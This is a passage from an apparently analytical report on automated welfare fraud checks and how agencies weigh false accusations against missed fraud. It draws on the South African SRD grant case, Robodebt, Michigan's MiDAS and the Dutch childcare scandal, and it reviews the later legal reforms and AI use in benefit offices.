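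In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), the High Court judge Twala found that the bank check treated every deposit as income, whatever the money was for. If a man with no income receives R700 from a neighbour to buy her medicine, the check puts him over the limit and he loses his R370 for the month. The campaigners who brought the case also said the check counted payments within a household twice. If a woman receives R700 and passes it all to her brother, both fail the check, although only one of them could have spent the money.

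The government argues that income should mean any money a person can use to survive that month. In its example, reported in GroundUp's *SRD grant increase is “simply unaffordable” says Treasury*, someone who receives a R1,000 gift one month and nothing the next should qualify only in the second month. This is a reasonable way to treat a gift, but it does not justify refusing the man whose deposit was for medicine. The bank check cannot tell the two deposits apart, so it gets some cases wrong even by the government's own definition.

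Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable because the government did not update them regularly. Someone could lose the grant because an old tax, student aid or unemployment insurance record still listed them. SASSA did not check whether the record was right, and the government said that applicants should keep their details up to date. Twala called it absurd to make applicants responsible for the government's databases.

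People could appeal online within 90 days, but only on the information in their application. The application form did not accept documents, so the man in the example could not send a note from his neighbour. This was harsher than HMRC's demand for paperwork, because even applicants who had evidence could not submit it. The government conceded in court that the appeal was too narrow.

### How a capped budget makes wrongful refusal cheap

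The regulations limited payments to the amount Parliament had set aside for the year. Twala found that the government knew more than 18.3 million people qualified but budgeted for only 10.5 million. With an accurate system, SASSA would therefore have found far more eligible people than it had money to pay.

A year of the grant costs R4,440 per person. Correcting a million wrongful refusals would cost SASSA about R4.4 billion a year, while stopping a million wrongful payments would save it the same amount. An agency near its spending limit therefore has good reason to look for wrongful payments and very little reason to look for wrongful refusals. People who are wrongly refused lose the money, and the narrow scope of the appeal keeps them from recovering it.

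Wrongful refusals can also make the budget look adequate. In April 2022 the government lowered the income limit from R595 to R350 and tightened the application rules, and monthly approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. It raised the limit to R624 that August after campaigners sued. In March 2023, SASSA approved 8.3 million of 14 million applications, and the National Treasury, the finance ministry, cut the annual budget from R44 billion to R36 billion. The government told the court that the grant had never run out of money. Twala replied that this was because the rules had kept eligible people out.

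He also found that officials used the checks for an "ulterior purpose", to exclude eligible people and save money. This is much stronger evidence of a deliberate weighting than a high error rate alone. The Treasury denied having this purpose and said the checks were meant to prevent fraud and waste. It also said anyone who passed the bank check would clearly be among the neediest, which suggests it worried more about wrongful payments than wrongful refusals.

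Money for the grant is short. The Treasury estimates that paying the current grant to 16.8 million people would cost R70.6 billion a year, about twice what it was spending in March 2025. But the government could ration the grant openly by lowering the income limit, as the campaigners' lawyer argued on appeal. This would at least favour the poorest, whereas the existing checks can exclude someone with nothing because of an old record or a relative's deposit.

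### The ruling and the appeal

In January 2025 Twala declared the bank and database checks unconstitutional, along with the online-only application, the ban on new evidence in appeals and the spending cap. He narrowed the definition of income to regular money from work, business or investments, and that of financial support to regular payments that a person has a legal right to receive. He also ordered the government to plan increases in the grant and the income limit.

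The government appealed, arguing that the grant is temporary, that Twala misunderstood what counts as income, and that he gave too little weight to the cost and to the government's right to set its own budget. If it loses, it wants at least 12 months to change the rules, because the risk of fraud would be high if the checks ended at once. This concern is fair, since the order abolishes the checks instead of letting SASSA use them as a reason to ask questions. The campaigners had suggested, as an alternative, that the court give SASSA six months to report on how it would fix the bank check, and order it to ignore the check's results until it had done so.

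The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. SASSA's lawyer acknowledged that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people but said they could appeal, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. An appeal can correct such an error only if it can consider new evidence. He also said that having staff decide the cases of about 15 million people would cause "administrative paralysis". Reviewing only the refusals could still leave staff with about 6.5 million cases, so SASSA would need a quick way for applicants to explain a deposit.

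Damons (2026) reported in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the court had still not ruled by 25 November. The government has extended the grant to March 2028. The Treasury has meanwhile pressed SASSA to use similar checks for children's, disability and old-age grants, according to *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (Institute for Economic Justice, 2026), a statement by one of the groups that brought the case.

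### How the two systems compare

| | British child benefit, first rollout | South African grant |
|---|---|---|
| When people lost money | Before HMRC asked for evidence | As soon as they failed a monthly check |
| Who had to produce evidence | The claimant, within a month | The applicant, who could add nothing new on appeal |
| How they could get it back | HMRC backdated payments once it confirmed eligibility | An online appeal on the original information |

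HMRC's mistakes were easier to reverse. It had settled 93% of the eligible cases by the end of December 2025, though it could not say how long families had waited on average. A delay also does more harm in South Africa, where the grant is less than half of the R855 a month that the government's poverty line allows for food. People may go hungry while they wait for an appeal, even if they later receive back pay.

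### What a small random check would have found

HMRC had sensibly begun with a random sample, but it then launched a different process from the one it had tested. It could have investigated a random sample of 400 new matches before stopping anyone's payments. Judging by the later results, about 90 of those people would have had payroll records showing they still worked in Britain, and about 13 would have lived in Northern Ireland. Cases where a child was born after the supposed absence might have alerted staff to the five-year search. HMRC would have estimated that about 59% of the people matched were eligible, give or take five percentage points, which is clearly worse than the 46% in the pilot before the PAYE check.

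SASSA could have phoned a few hundred people it was about to refuse and asked about the deposit or record that counted against them. Officials already had an October 2021 report, which the judgment attributes to the research unit SALDRU and a Treasury team, estimating that old employment data led SASSA to refuse 35% of eligible claimants. That was about 4.5 million people, potentially almost everyone it was refusing. If the estimate was even roughly right, a sample of 100 refusals would have exposed the problem. The calls would have missed people who never managed to apply because they had no phone or internet access, so SASSA would have needed to look for them separately, for example with a household survey.

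## Whether error weighting caused the disasters

If officials in the Netherlands, Michigan and Australia caused the disasters by treating missed fraud as much worse than false accusations, officials with the opposite priorities should have avoided most of the harm. Other proposed causes are the law, bad data, discrimination, savings targets and dishonest officials. Some of these compete with the weighting explanation, while others explain why officials weighted the errors that way.

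### Rules that no weighting could save

Many lawyers think Robodebt failed because it was unlawful. A lawyer named Townsend told the legal magazine LSJ that nobody can establish an overpayment in a particular fortnight by averaging a year's income. On this view, officials had no right to average someone's earnings, however they weighed missed overpayments against false accusations.

This is correct about the law, but it doesn't explain why officials chose an unlawful method when they could have asked employers for the fortnightly figures. It also doesn't apply to the Netherlands, where the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until 2019.

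If Australia had passed the retrospective law that officials first thought they needed, someone who worked for half the year and spent the other half on benefit could still have faced a debt of thousands of dollars, and the debt would have been lawful. Whiteford, the Royal Commission's expert on claimants' incomes, told ANU Reporter that Australia had amended its social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage claimants to take part-time and casual work. Legalised income averaging would have penalised many claimants for taking that work.

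### Bad data and untested software

Robodebt's software was also poor. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted by the Tasmanian Times, the software sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it counted earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. Human Services launched the full system in 2016 but did not plan to test its screens on users until 2017.

In *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe explain part of the Dutch scandal in a similar way, using a safety engineering method for finding dangers in how the parts of an organisation interact. Several divisions of the tax authorities recorded fraud signals in one database under different standards, so caseworkers could not tell who had entered a signal or acted on it. The authorities also kept a monitoring list of people suspected of fraud or gross negligence, who stayed on it for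 an average of 4.8 years. Any new signal about them sent their case to a caseworker. Until 2019, the authorities also used data from the list to train and test their risk models.

Repeated checks are dangerous for honest people when any fault counts against them. If each check has a one-in-three chance of finding a fault in an honest family's file, a family checked five times has an 87% chance of at least one fault being found.

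Enbergs and colleagues also report that debt-collection staff misunderstood a mark called "1x1". It meant that a case needed further assessment, but staff believed it meant proven fraud and refused the person a payment plan. This is an alternative to the weighting explanation, because even staff who considered a false accusation ten times as bad as a missed fraud would have refused the plan if they thought someone had already established the person's guilt.

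Bad data alone can't explain why so many errors went against claimants. *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare* (Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe) lists flawed information as a cause of both undeserved benefits and unjust investigations. Michigan's lost records led to some overpayments as well as false accusations. But when a claimant's answers went missing, the agency chose to put the risk of error on the claimant by treating the gap as evidence of fraud.

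### Discrimination

Discrimination is a good explanation of which Dutch families suffered but a weaker one of how many did, because the same number of checks made without regard to nationality would have ruined other families instead. There is also much less evidence that nationality or ethnicity determined whom Michigan and Australia accused.

Cofone and Strandburg argue that bad decisions about people with little influence are more likely to go uncorrected, because those people have less political power and less money to seek redress. Their argument applies to poor claimants of any background, and it may help explain why all three systems ran for so long.

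### Savings, hostility and concealment

The Royal Commission put much of the blame on public servants' eagerness to "oblige ministers on a quest for savings". It also found that welfare fraud was minuscule and criticised politicians on both sides for suggesting otherwise. Serena Wilson, the Social Services official who later turned out to have misled the Ombudsman, testified that the government usually started with finding savings and rarely with a problem. Morrison said his focus was on fraud, according to The New Daily's *Morrison ‘looking for problems’ to justify welfare cuts* (2023).

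Wilson is not an ideal witness, but the documents support her on the importance of savings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) quotes a draft brief for Morrison from January 2015, which forecast that the averaging proposal would save A$1.2 billion, more than enough to pay for all the other proposals in the brief. The NACC accepted Morrison's evidence that he never asked officials to avoid changing the law, but they could have felt pressure to find the money without being asked.

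Concealment helped Robodebt to start and to continue. The NACC thinks that if officials had sought competent independent legal advice, ministers would very probably not have approved the scheme without a new law, if at all. Some officials deceived their colleagues, and others kept quiet. Two people at Social Services told the NACC that they had found the proposal laughable or so bad that it made them want to swear, but they didn't tell Human Services this at the time. A colleague warned internally in November 2014 that the department could not let debts calculated this way "reach a tribunal".

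In two accounts, however, concealment protected a policy that officials already felt pressure to deliver. The NACC attributes Mark Withnell's deception partly to his branch's ignorance of social security law, and partly to an unrealistic timetable and a superior's pressure to deliver the scheme within its early cost forecasts. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* argues more generally that insecure senior officials try to please ministers, who can later say that nobody told them about the problem.

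A savings target can itself produce an extreme weighting. If it counts every dollar recovered and deducts nothing for mistakes, it gives false accusations no weight, so the action threshold is zero. An official who cared only about the target would pursue anyone likely to pay more than the cost of collection, even without disliking claimants. A hostile official might also pursue debts too small to cover the cost of collecting them. The Royal Commission said it was unknown how many of the debts Robodebt recovered were that small, so this test can't yet distinguish hostility from a desire for savings.

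### Reversing the error costs and improving the data

Suppose officials in all three places had considered a false accusation ten times as bad as a missed fraud or overpayment, and so needed to be 90.9% sure before acting. Or suppose they had kept their actual priorities and still ruled against people who failed to reply or produce a document, but had started with complete and accurate data.

| | Same rule, error costs reversed | Good data, same adverse default | Explanation this supports |
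|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Huge debts remain, but most unproven fraud labels disappear | Huge debts remain | The all-or-nothing rule |
| Michigan | Nearly all automated fraud findings disappear, if officials check their accuracy | Many false debts disappear, but false findings of intent remain | Error weighting and the adverse default |
| Australia | Most debts based only on averaging disappear | Nearly all false debts disappear | Error weighting and missing fortnightly data |

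Dutch officials could be certain that the rule required a family to repay its whole benefit. A higher standard of proof would have helped only where officials acted on suspicion, as when they labelled parents fraudsters or stopped payments to everyone who used a suspect childcare agency. With better data, officials might even have found more families with small sums unpaid.

This test treats the Dutch rule as fixed, but officials who cared more about harm to honest families could have pressed years earlier for the milder reading that the court adopted in 2019. The actual officials' priorities may therefore have helped keep the rule in place, but they were judging how harsh repayment should be, which had little to do with the probability of fraud.

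In Michigan, the agency upheld only about 15% of the automated findings on review, far below the 90.9% threshold. If officials had believed that MiDAS was right 95% of the time, reversing the error weights would not have changed whom they accused, but it would have given them a much stronger reason to check the 95% figure.

The officials would have expected five of every 100 findings to be false. If they considered a missed fraud ten times as bad as a false accusation, those five false accusations would together count as half a missed fraud. If they instead considered a false accusation ten times as bad as a missed fraud, the five would count as 50 missed frauds, and a check that could prevent them would be worth 100 times as much. Error weights therefore affect how hard an agency looks for its mistakes as well as what it does with doubtful cases.

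Weekly wage records would also have helped in Michigan, where many false findings were based on averaged wages. But MiDAS would still have treated a failure to respond as proof of lying, even when an honest mistake had caused the overpayment.

In Australia, even if 50 of every 80 averaged debts were correct, which is a generous assumption, precision was only 62.5%. Officials who needed to be 90.9% sure would have had to resume asking employers for details. They could not have completed 866,857 reviews that way without many more staff, and the promised savings would have shrunk.

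Fortnightly pay records would have prevented most of the false debts even if people had ignored every letter. But the bad-data explanation seems incomplete, because Human Services had the power to obtain those records, as it eventually did in Deanna Amato's case. It lacked them mainly because it had decided to save its own staff's time and make claimants find the evidence.

### Dedyaev's ratchet

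Dedyaev asks who bears the cost of an error, which need not depend on anyone's values. Suppose a false accusation does $5,000 of harm and a missed fraud costs $1,000. The agency should then act only when the probability of fraud is at least 83%. If it bears only $250 of the harm and ignores the rest, it will act at 20%. Making the agency pay for the harm its false accusations do would raise the threshold even if its managers cared only about their budget.

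His study compares six American systems: unemployment insurance in Michigan and New York, Medicaid managed care in Illinois, homelessness prevention in Los Angeles County, child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and help for young people leaving foster care in Washington State. He reconstructs each system at two or three dates, 14 in all, from 52 documents. At each date he grades six features:

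- how far the system's actual function matches its declared one
- how well appeals work
- how firmly the law entrenches the system
- where people can intervene
- which results the agency treats as success
- who bears the cost of false positives

Dedyaev concludes that the last of these matters most. When the Los Angeles system makes a mistake, someone may get help they didn't need, whereas MiDAS took money from innocent people. He also argues that systems shift easily from supporting people to controlling them, because an agency can count the money it saves much more easily than the harm it prevents. They shift back only when a court, a legislature or a public scandal forces them to, and he calls this a ratchet. He cites New York's unsupported claim of $36 billion in prevented fraud as evidence that agencies publicise savings they can't verify.

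The slide is not inevitable in his account. Washington's legislature strengthened its supportive programme twice through ordinary laws, in 2018 and 2022. Outside pressure does not always work. In Allegheny County, nine years of independent evaluations, journalism and federal scrutiny changed none of the six features.

His argument is partly circular because he uses who bears the burden of false positives to decide whether a system is supportive or controlling, then names the same feature as the decisive cause. That feature also hardly changed in the established systems he studied, so it can't explain when a system began to deteriorate. The comparison with Los Angeles is weak because that system chooses people to help and can't accuse them, though it can still harm people it overlooks if they then lose their homes.

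Michigan is Dedyaev's main example of a system that was harder to reverse than to start. He contrasts the single administrative decision that started the automated findings with nine years of outside intervention and a $20 million settlement. But this leaves out the more than $47 million that Michigan paid to build the system. The agency's director also switched off the automatic findings after less than two years. Claimants had sued four months earlier, which may have influenced her, but no court had ordered her to do it. Stopping the findings was fairly easy, although compensating people was slow. Dedyaev had said in advance that an easy reversal through ordinary management would count against his theory, and the director's decision comes close to one.

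His argument that crises do not cause the slide also relies on a factual mistake. He says that the Michigan and New York systems both emerged from the pandemic, but his own table dates MiDAS, the Michigan system, to 2013. He did all the grading himself and chose each case because it illustrated part of the mechanism. He acknowledges that documents are most plentiful where there has been open conflict, and that a key experiment on the Los Angeles programme is still unpublished. The ratchet is a plausible hypothesis, but 14 snapshots graded by one person are weak evidence for a general law.

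Dutch priorities seem instead to have swung back and forth. Segeren and colleagues interviewed experts and analysed documents about the two national agencies that run much of Dutch social insurance. These agencies must both serve citizens and enforce rules against them, and the balance depends on politics. A focus on efficiency and fraud in the early 2010s helped cause the childcare scandal, which by the early 2020s had shifted attention to careful treatment of citizens. Efficiency is now becoming a priority again because of staff shortages and enthusiasm for AI. The shift towards care needed a scandal, as Dedyaev would predict, but it also reached agencies that had not run the childcare benefit, which shows that priorities can change across a whole field.

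### Lopsided errors as a warning sign

Cofone and Strandburg treat lopsided errors as a warning sign because operators may work hard to avoid errors their superiors notice and neglect those that harm other people. Automating the decision doesn't remove this self-interest, because someone still designs or buys the system. (Cofone and Strandburg call a decision positive when it benefits the person, so their "false negatives" include false accusations.)

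They accept that some imbalance is justified. They argue that refusing food stamps to a family that needs them is almost certainly worse for society than giving them to a family that doesn't. A system that wrongly refuses many more families than it wrongly pays therefore needs an explanation. They call such a pattern a clue, but "not conclusive", since errors of one kind may be harder to prevent.

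Their method needs care where fraud is rare. They expect random errors to be symmetric, but equal error rates can produce very unequal numbers of errors. If 2% of people commit fraud and a test misjudges 5% of honest people and 5% of fraudsters, it produces 49 false accusations for each missed fraud, even though nobody designed it to favour either error. An auditor should compare the rates first, then ask whether the agency should accuse anyone on the basis of a test that produces those numbers.

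The error rates may not exist. Michigan's review shows how many of the state's fraud findings were wrong, but not how much fraud MiDAS missed, so the system may have been bad at both catching fraud and avoiding false accusations. Cofone and Strandburg also consider missing error rates a warning sign, because their absence suggests that the operator put too little effort into getting decisions right.

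### Chosen weights, targets and ignorance

The clearest evidence that a weighting was chosen deliberately is a document that compares the two errors. Dedyaev found one in Washington, where the designers of the foster care system recorded which kind of error they would tolerate. The nearest equivalent in the three disasters is the contractor's advice that Michigan should overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud, but the contractor gave no ratio between the two errors.

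A record of officials rejecting a more accurate design would also be revealing, and Human Services had part of one. The NACC quotes a December 2014 planning document which found that averaging increased debts by 13.06%. If this figure referred to the value of the debts and was included in the A$1.2 billion forecast, averaging added roughly A$140 million to the expected savings. The planners had therefore measured how averaging affected the debts, but the NACC doesn't quote anyone asking how much of the increase was false.

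If a target implicitly sets how an agency weighs false accusations against missed fraud, that weighting should change when the target does. If an agency raises its recovery target and then accuses more people on the same evidence, while claimants' behaviour stays the same, the target is probably responsible. To check this, investigators would need the dates of savings forecasts, staffing decisions and changes to cut-offs. The Royal Commission recommended that Australian departments document the assumptions behind such forecasts, including their data sources, and give them to the finance department. If Robodebt's planners had also been required to state what share of the debts would be wrong, they would have had to give a figure or admit that nobody knew.

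The easiest way to test whether officials were unaware of a system's errors is to look at what they do when they learn about them. Officials who had overestimated the system's accuracy should stop or repair it, but those who had knowingly accepted the false accusations have no new reason to stop. Officials trying to meet a target may continue until someone changes the target.

Michigan's director stopped the automatic findings after staff warned her, which is some evidence that she had misjudged the system, but the agency kept collecting the debts. Human Services kept averaging after about 29 tribunal decisions against it. The government hired the consultancy PwC to help fix the scheme, but never took delivery of the critical report PwC prepared.

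## Legal rules on proof and automated decisions since the scandals

Most of the laws passed or proposed since the scandals deal with whether a computer may decide a case alone. They contain much less on who must prove an overpayment or whether payment continues during a dispute, although either question can matter more to someone accused of owing money. American unemployment insurance has the most detailed rules on all three questions.

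### The 2015 federal rules on unemployment overpayments

In September 2015 the director of Michigan's unemployment agency told a federal official that the agency had found no rule against automated fraud findings. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 1-16* (2015), issued on 1 October, bars automated systems from deciding that a claimant committed fraud, because a person has to judge whether the claimant is credible and whether they meant to deceive. States must follow it to qualify for the federal grants that pay for running their programmes.

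The letter also makes the state responsible for establishing the facts. If a data match suggests that a claimant has been working, staff must verify it and give the claimant a chance to answer before they find an overpayment. If the claimant's account conflicts with other information, staff must contact the claimant again, explain the conflict and allow a rebuttal. As in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, they don't have to hold a full hearing first, but they must presume that the claimant is still eligible until they decide.

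The U.S. Department of Labor's *Federal Requirements to Protect Claimant Rights in State Unemployment Compensation Overpayment Prevention* explains that staff must verify a database match by checking with the employer or the claimant, and that checking a second database does not count. For example, if a match comes up on the Tuesday of a claim's fifth week, the state has until the Friday of the sixth week to make a decision or pay.

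If a claimant ignores a proper request for information, the same document allows the state to stop payment until the claimant replies, but not to treat silence alone as proof that earlier payments were wrong. This limit is sensible because a claimant who replies late can restart future payments, whereas MiDAS turned a missed message into a debt and a fraud finding.

States may no longer spread a quarter's wages across the weeks in that quarter, as MiDAS did with Khadija Cole's. They may still average earnings over a pay period of up to a month if neither the employer nor the claimant supplies weekly figures after a second request. That average can also be wrong if someone loses a job partway through the pay period.

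The rules leave other gaps. A computer may find an overpayment without fraud if the claimant does not reply and the employer's information establishes the amount for each week. State law can cut the claimant's time to respond from 30 days to seven. Once the state has made its finding, it can usually start collecting before a judge hears the appeal, so a person in Grant Bauserman's position could still lose a tax refund while disputing the debt. (If the state offers waivers, it must first give the person time to ask for one.)

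The department still lists the letter as active, but many states seem to follow it loosely. NELP (2023) reported that these states commonly treated most overpayments as fraud with little evidence of intent.

### Michigan's two statutes

Michigan enacted a ban on automated fraud findings in January 2017, and it took effect that April. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Act No. 522* (2016), the state's unemployment agency cannot find fraud solely because a computer has detected a discrepancy. An employee must examine the facts and independently determine that the person broke the rules on purpose. To prove fraud from unreported earnings, the agency must also have weekly wage figures from the employer.

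In *Unemp. Benefit Reduction; Penalties* (2016), a bill analysis for legislators, the Michigan Senate Fiscal Agency expected human review and a shorter time limit for pursuing fraud to lead to "significantly fewer actions for fraud". It warned that the penalty fund would lose money and that programmes relying on the fund might need taxpayers' money instead. The agency counted the lost penalties as a cost of the bill but did not count the benefit to people who would no longer pay penalties they did not owe.

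A second law, the Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled House Bill No. 5166* (2017), cut the usual penalty for a first fraud to the amount overpaid but kept a penalty of four times that amount for identity thieves. The two penalties roughly match the distinction between disputed incomes and stolen identities, which was so important during the pandemic.

If an agency accuses someone of taking $1,000 and only money is counted, the action threshold under the old penalty was 83%, because an innocent person who owed nothing would lose $5,000, while missing a real fraud would cost the state $1,000. Under the lower penalty, the innocent person would lose $2,000, so the threshold is 67%. Neither law specifies a percentage for how sure the employee must be.

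According to the Michigan House Fiscal Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency (UIA) Revisions* (2017), related bills required the agency to look for a person's latest address in voter, tax and postal records, and to reconsider old decisions sent to the wrong address. These provisions may protect honest people better than the lower penalty, because they reduce the number who lose by default. The Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Employment Security Act* (1936), as it stood in August 2025, kept the ban on computer-only findings and still sent some penalty money to the fund that helps pay for the agency.

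### European limits on automated decisions

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a wholly automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Cutting off a benefit has such an effect. But the article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Dutch law, for example, allows automated decisions that a public task requires, as long as they don't involve profiling. A Dutch agency can therefore let a computer recalculate a benefit from income records.

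In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it much harder for a welfare agency to argue that its risk score falls outside Article 22 because a member of staff makes the final decision. The case began when a bank refused a loan to someone with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and kept the weights of the factors secret. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant would have had little protection, because the bank did not know how the score worked and SCHUFA could say that it had not made a decision.

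The same reasoning could cover benefits. The Dutch tax authorities stopped childcare payments as soon as the risk model selected a family, so in practice the score decided whether the family was paid. Rotterdam's model is a harder case because a high score led only to an investigation. It is unclear whether a home visit is a serious enough effect to count. It can also be hard to tell whether staff draw strongly on a score. If they agree with it in 95 cases out of 100, they may be deferring to it, or they may have checked every file and found it reliable.

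The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Suppliers must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, keep logs and let staff override it. Authorities must assess its effects on people's rights before first using it, and must tell people that they are using it. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The original Act gave authorities until August 2030 to bring existing systems into line.

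Suppliers must also achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and declare it, but the Act sets no minimum and lets them report figures that make a system look much better than it is. The test in the first section's example judged 94,900 of 100,000 people correctly, so its supplier could advertise 94.9% accuracy even though 73% of the people it flagged were honest.

The Act also leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. Robodebt's central calculation was a division, so the Act would probably not have covered it. Article 22 does not have this gap, because it applies to any wholly automated decision.

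EU law has few rules on the burden of proof in benefit cases. The one important exception is a directive from 2000, which requires an agency to prove that it did not discriminate if a claimant shows facts that suggest racial discrimination in social security. But the directive does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality, which was one of the risk factors in the Dutch childcare model. The data protection rules and the AI Act do not require agencies to keep paying benefits during a dispute. In the Netherlands, objecting to a decision does not normally suspend it.

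### Australia's unfinished framework

Australian law has long allowed officials to let computer programs make social security decisions. In July 2023 the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions across government, with a clear way to seek review. It also recommended a body to audit such systems, as iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported. The government accepted both recommendations.

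The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025. Its *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024) records more than 40 submissions and conversations with 46 interested parties. In April 2026 the Australian Government (2026) said the department was still developing the framework for automated decision-making. Three months later, the government again promised to develop one in its *AI Consumer safety priorities*. Fraser, a legal academic at Queensland University of Technology, noted that this supposedly new priority dated from the Royal Commission's report.

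Kate Chaney, an independent MP, lost patience and introduced her own bill in September 2026. Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) says that an algorithm made the final decisions on older people's aged care funding for most of a year, and that nobody could override its mistakes. Her bill would require human oversight of high-risk decisions and a right to quick review. It is unlikely to pass without the government's support.

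The government plans to make its framework technology-neutral, so it could cover a simple averaging formula as well as AI. From 10 December 2026, a smaller reform will require organisations covered by the Privacy Act to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of decisions they largely automate and the personal information they use. But Deanna Amato could not have learned from such a general notice how officials had calculated her debt.

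### Britain's two acts of 2025

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with looser rules. An organisation can now generally make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, provided it tells the person and lets them comment, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. Stricter rules remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

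The change may affect benefits less than other fields, since a 1998 law already let a computer make social security decisions in place of an official. The new safeguards apply mainly after a decision and help only people who respond. An agency that sends its letters to an old address will wrongly penalise some people who never learn that they could have asked for a human to intervene.

The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 lets DWP require banks to find and report accounts that receive certain benefits and show signs of ineligibility, such as savings above Universal Credit's £16,000 limit. DWP can also take money directly from the accounts of some people who no longer claim benefits and refuse to repay a debt. In October 2026, ministers listed the Act among the measures they expect to save £14.6 billion by the end of 2030–31, according to UK Parliament.

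The government points to several safeguards for the bank checks. Banks must not send DWP details of people's transactions, an independent reviewer reports on the power every year, and a member of staff decides what to do about each match. A match is supposed to be a reason to look at a claim, not proof of fraud. This is right, because an account can hold money that doesn't count towards the savings limit. A claimant may be looking after money for a relative, or may have just received injury compensation, which the limit ignores for a year.

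But HMRC staff also decided to stop each family's child benefit, and most of the families turned out to be eligible. DWP's ordinary rules let it suspend payment when a question arises about someone's entitlement. So unless DWP asks for an explanation first, a bank match could leave an honest claimant without money while staff investigate.

### How much human review can do

All of these reforms rely on people to catch a computer's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies on such oversight. Some restricted wholly automated decisions, and others called for staff to use their discretion or make a meaningful contribution. Green argues that people are generally bad at this oversight. They follow wrong advice and override good advice, so a human reviewer can make a faulty system look acceptable without making it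 safe, and may then take the blame for a system that senior officials chose.

Michigan's experience partly supports Green. The state reversed nearly half of the fraud findings that staff had helped to make. It reversed a larger share of the automated findings, perhaps only because staff handled different kinds of cases.

The example in the first section shows how good a reviewer would need to be. The test flags 1,800 fraudsters and 4,900 honest people. If a reviewer clears 80% of the honest people and mistakenly clears 5% of the fraudsters, 1,710 fraudsters and 980 honest people remain, and precision rises from 27% to 64%. An agency that considers a false accusation ten times as bad as a missed fraud needs precision of 90.9%. To reach that, the reviewer would have to clear 96.5% of the honest people, which is very unlikely without information the computer did not have.

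The information available to reviewers therefore matters more than their presence. A Michigan employee with weekly wage records can correct an averaging error, but a Dutch civil servant could do little with an unexplained risk score. Green proposes a much better test than whether a human signed the decision. Before using an algorithm, agencies would have to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, then give the public a say in whether to allow the algorithm.

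### Burdens of proof without a loss ratio

| | Who must establish the facts | May a computer decide alone? | Does payment continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, unemployment insurance | The state | Not for fraud, but sometimes for other overpayments | Until the state makes a finding, unless the claimant ignores a proper request |
| European Union | Mostly a matter for national law | Only under an exception to Article 22 | A matter for national law |
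| Australia | The government, if it relies on averaged income | Yes, in social security | Officials may continue it during a review |
| United Kingdom | Whoever has the information or can get it | Usually, if the person can ask for a human | DWP may suspend it |

None of these rules sets a loss ratio. Even the American letter, which details how to gather evidence, does not specify how strong that evidence must be. The ordinary civil standard, more likely than not, implies a ratio of one, whether the mistake is a $50 deduction or a finding of fraud. The *Mathews* factors come closer to setting a ratio, but judges do not assign numbers to them.

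The American rules come closest to placing the burden of proof on the state. If neither the employer nor the claimant supplies wage figures for the weeks in question, the state usually cannot find that the claimant was overpaid. The outcome of Amato's case has a similar effect in Australia, but only for debts based on averaged income.

In Britain, the House of Lords set out a broader principle in *Kerr v Department for Social Development* (2004). A man had claimed help with the cost of his brother's funeral. His entitlement depended partly on whether his other siblings received certain benefits. He had lost touch with them, but the department could check its own records. The judges held that claimants must supply the facts they can reasonably be expected to know, while the department must find out what it can for itself and bear the consequences if it doesn't. On that reasoning, HMRC should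 have checked its payroll records before it stopped anyone's child benefit.

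## AI agents in benefit offices and whether they follow stated error costs

None of these laws sets a loss ratio, but an agency could write one into its instructions to an AI agent. An AI agent is a system built on a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, that can act on a case as well as give advice, for example by requesting records or stopping a payment. By late 2026 the main British and Australian benefit agencies had not reported letting such an agent decide a claim or stop a payment. Researchers have tested whether language models follow instructions about error costs, mostly using medical cases. The better models usually adjust in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount.

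### What agencies have in use

Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran Robodebt, is the most explicit about its use of AI. In its *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement*, it says "We do not use AI to process claims" and promises that a human makes the final decision wherever AI assists. It kept this wording when it revised the statement in May 2026. But its *Automation and Artificial Intelligence (AI) use* says that ordinary automation processes some basic claims with predictable outcomes. The agency therefore restricts AI more tightly than ordinary software, although Robodebt's averaging was ordinary software.

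The AI tasks in use are modest. Services Australia's *How we use Artificial Intelligence* lists sorting customers' questions by theme and checking the quality of uploaded documents. Information Age's *Centrelink defends AI pilots* reported in 2025 that the agency had also piloted machine learning to flag possibly fraudulent disaster relief claims for staff to check before payment. The pilots produced risk scores, and a trained analyst decided whether a flagged claim needed investigation. The agency would not tell Information Age what its model associated with fraud. iTnews' *Services Australia refines public data to guide external AI use* reported that the agency's chief executive told senators it had "no current plans to use AI" to decide what people are entitled to.

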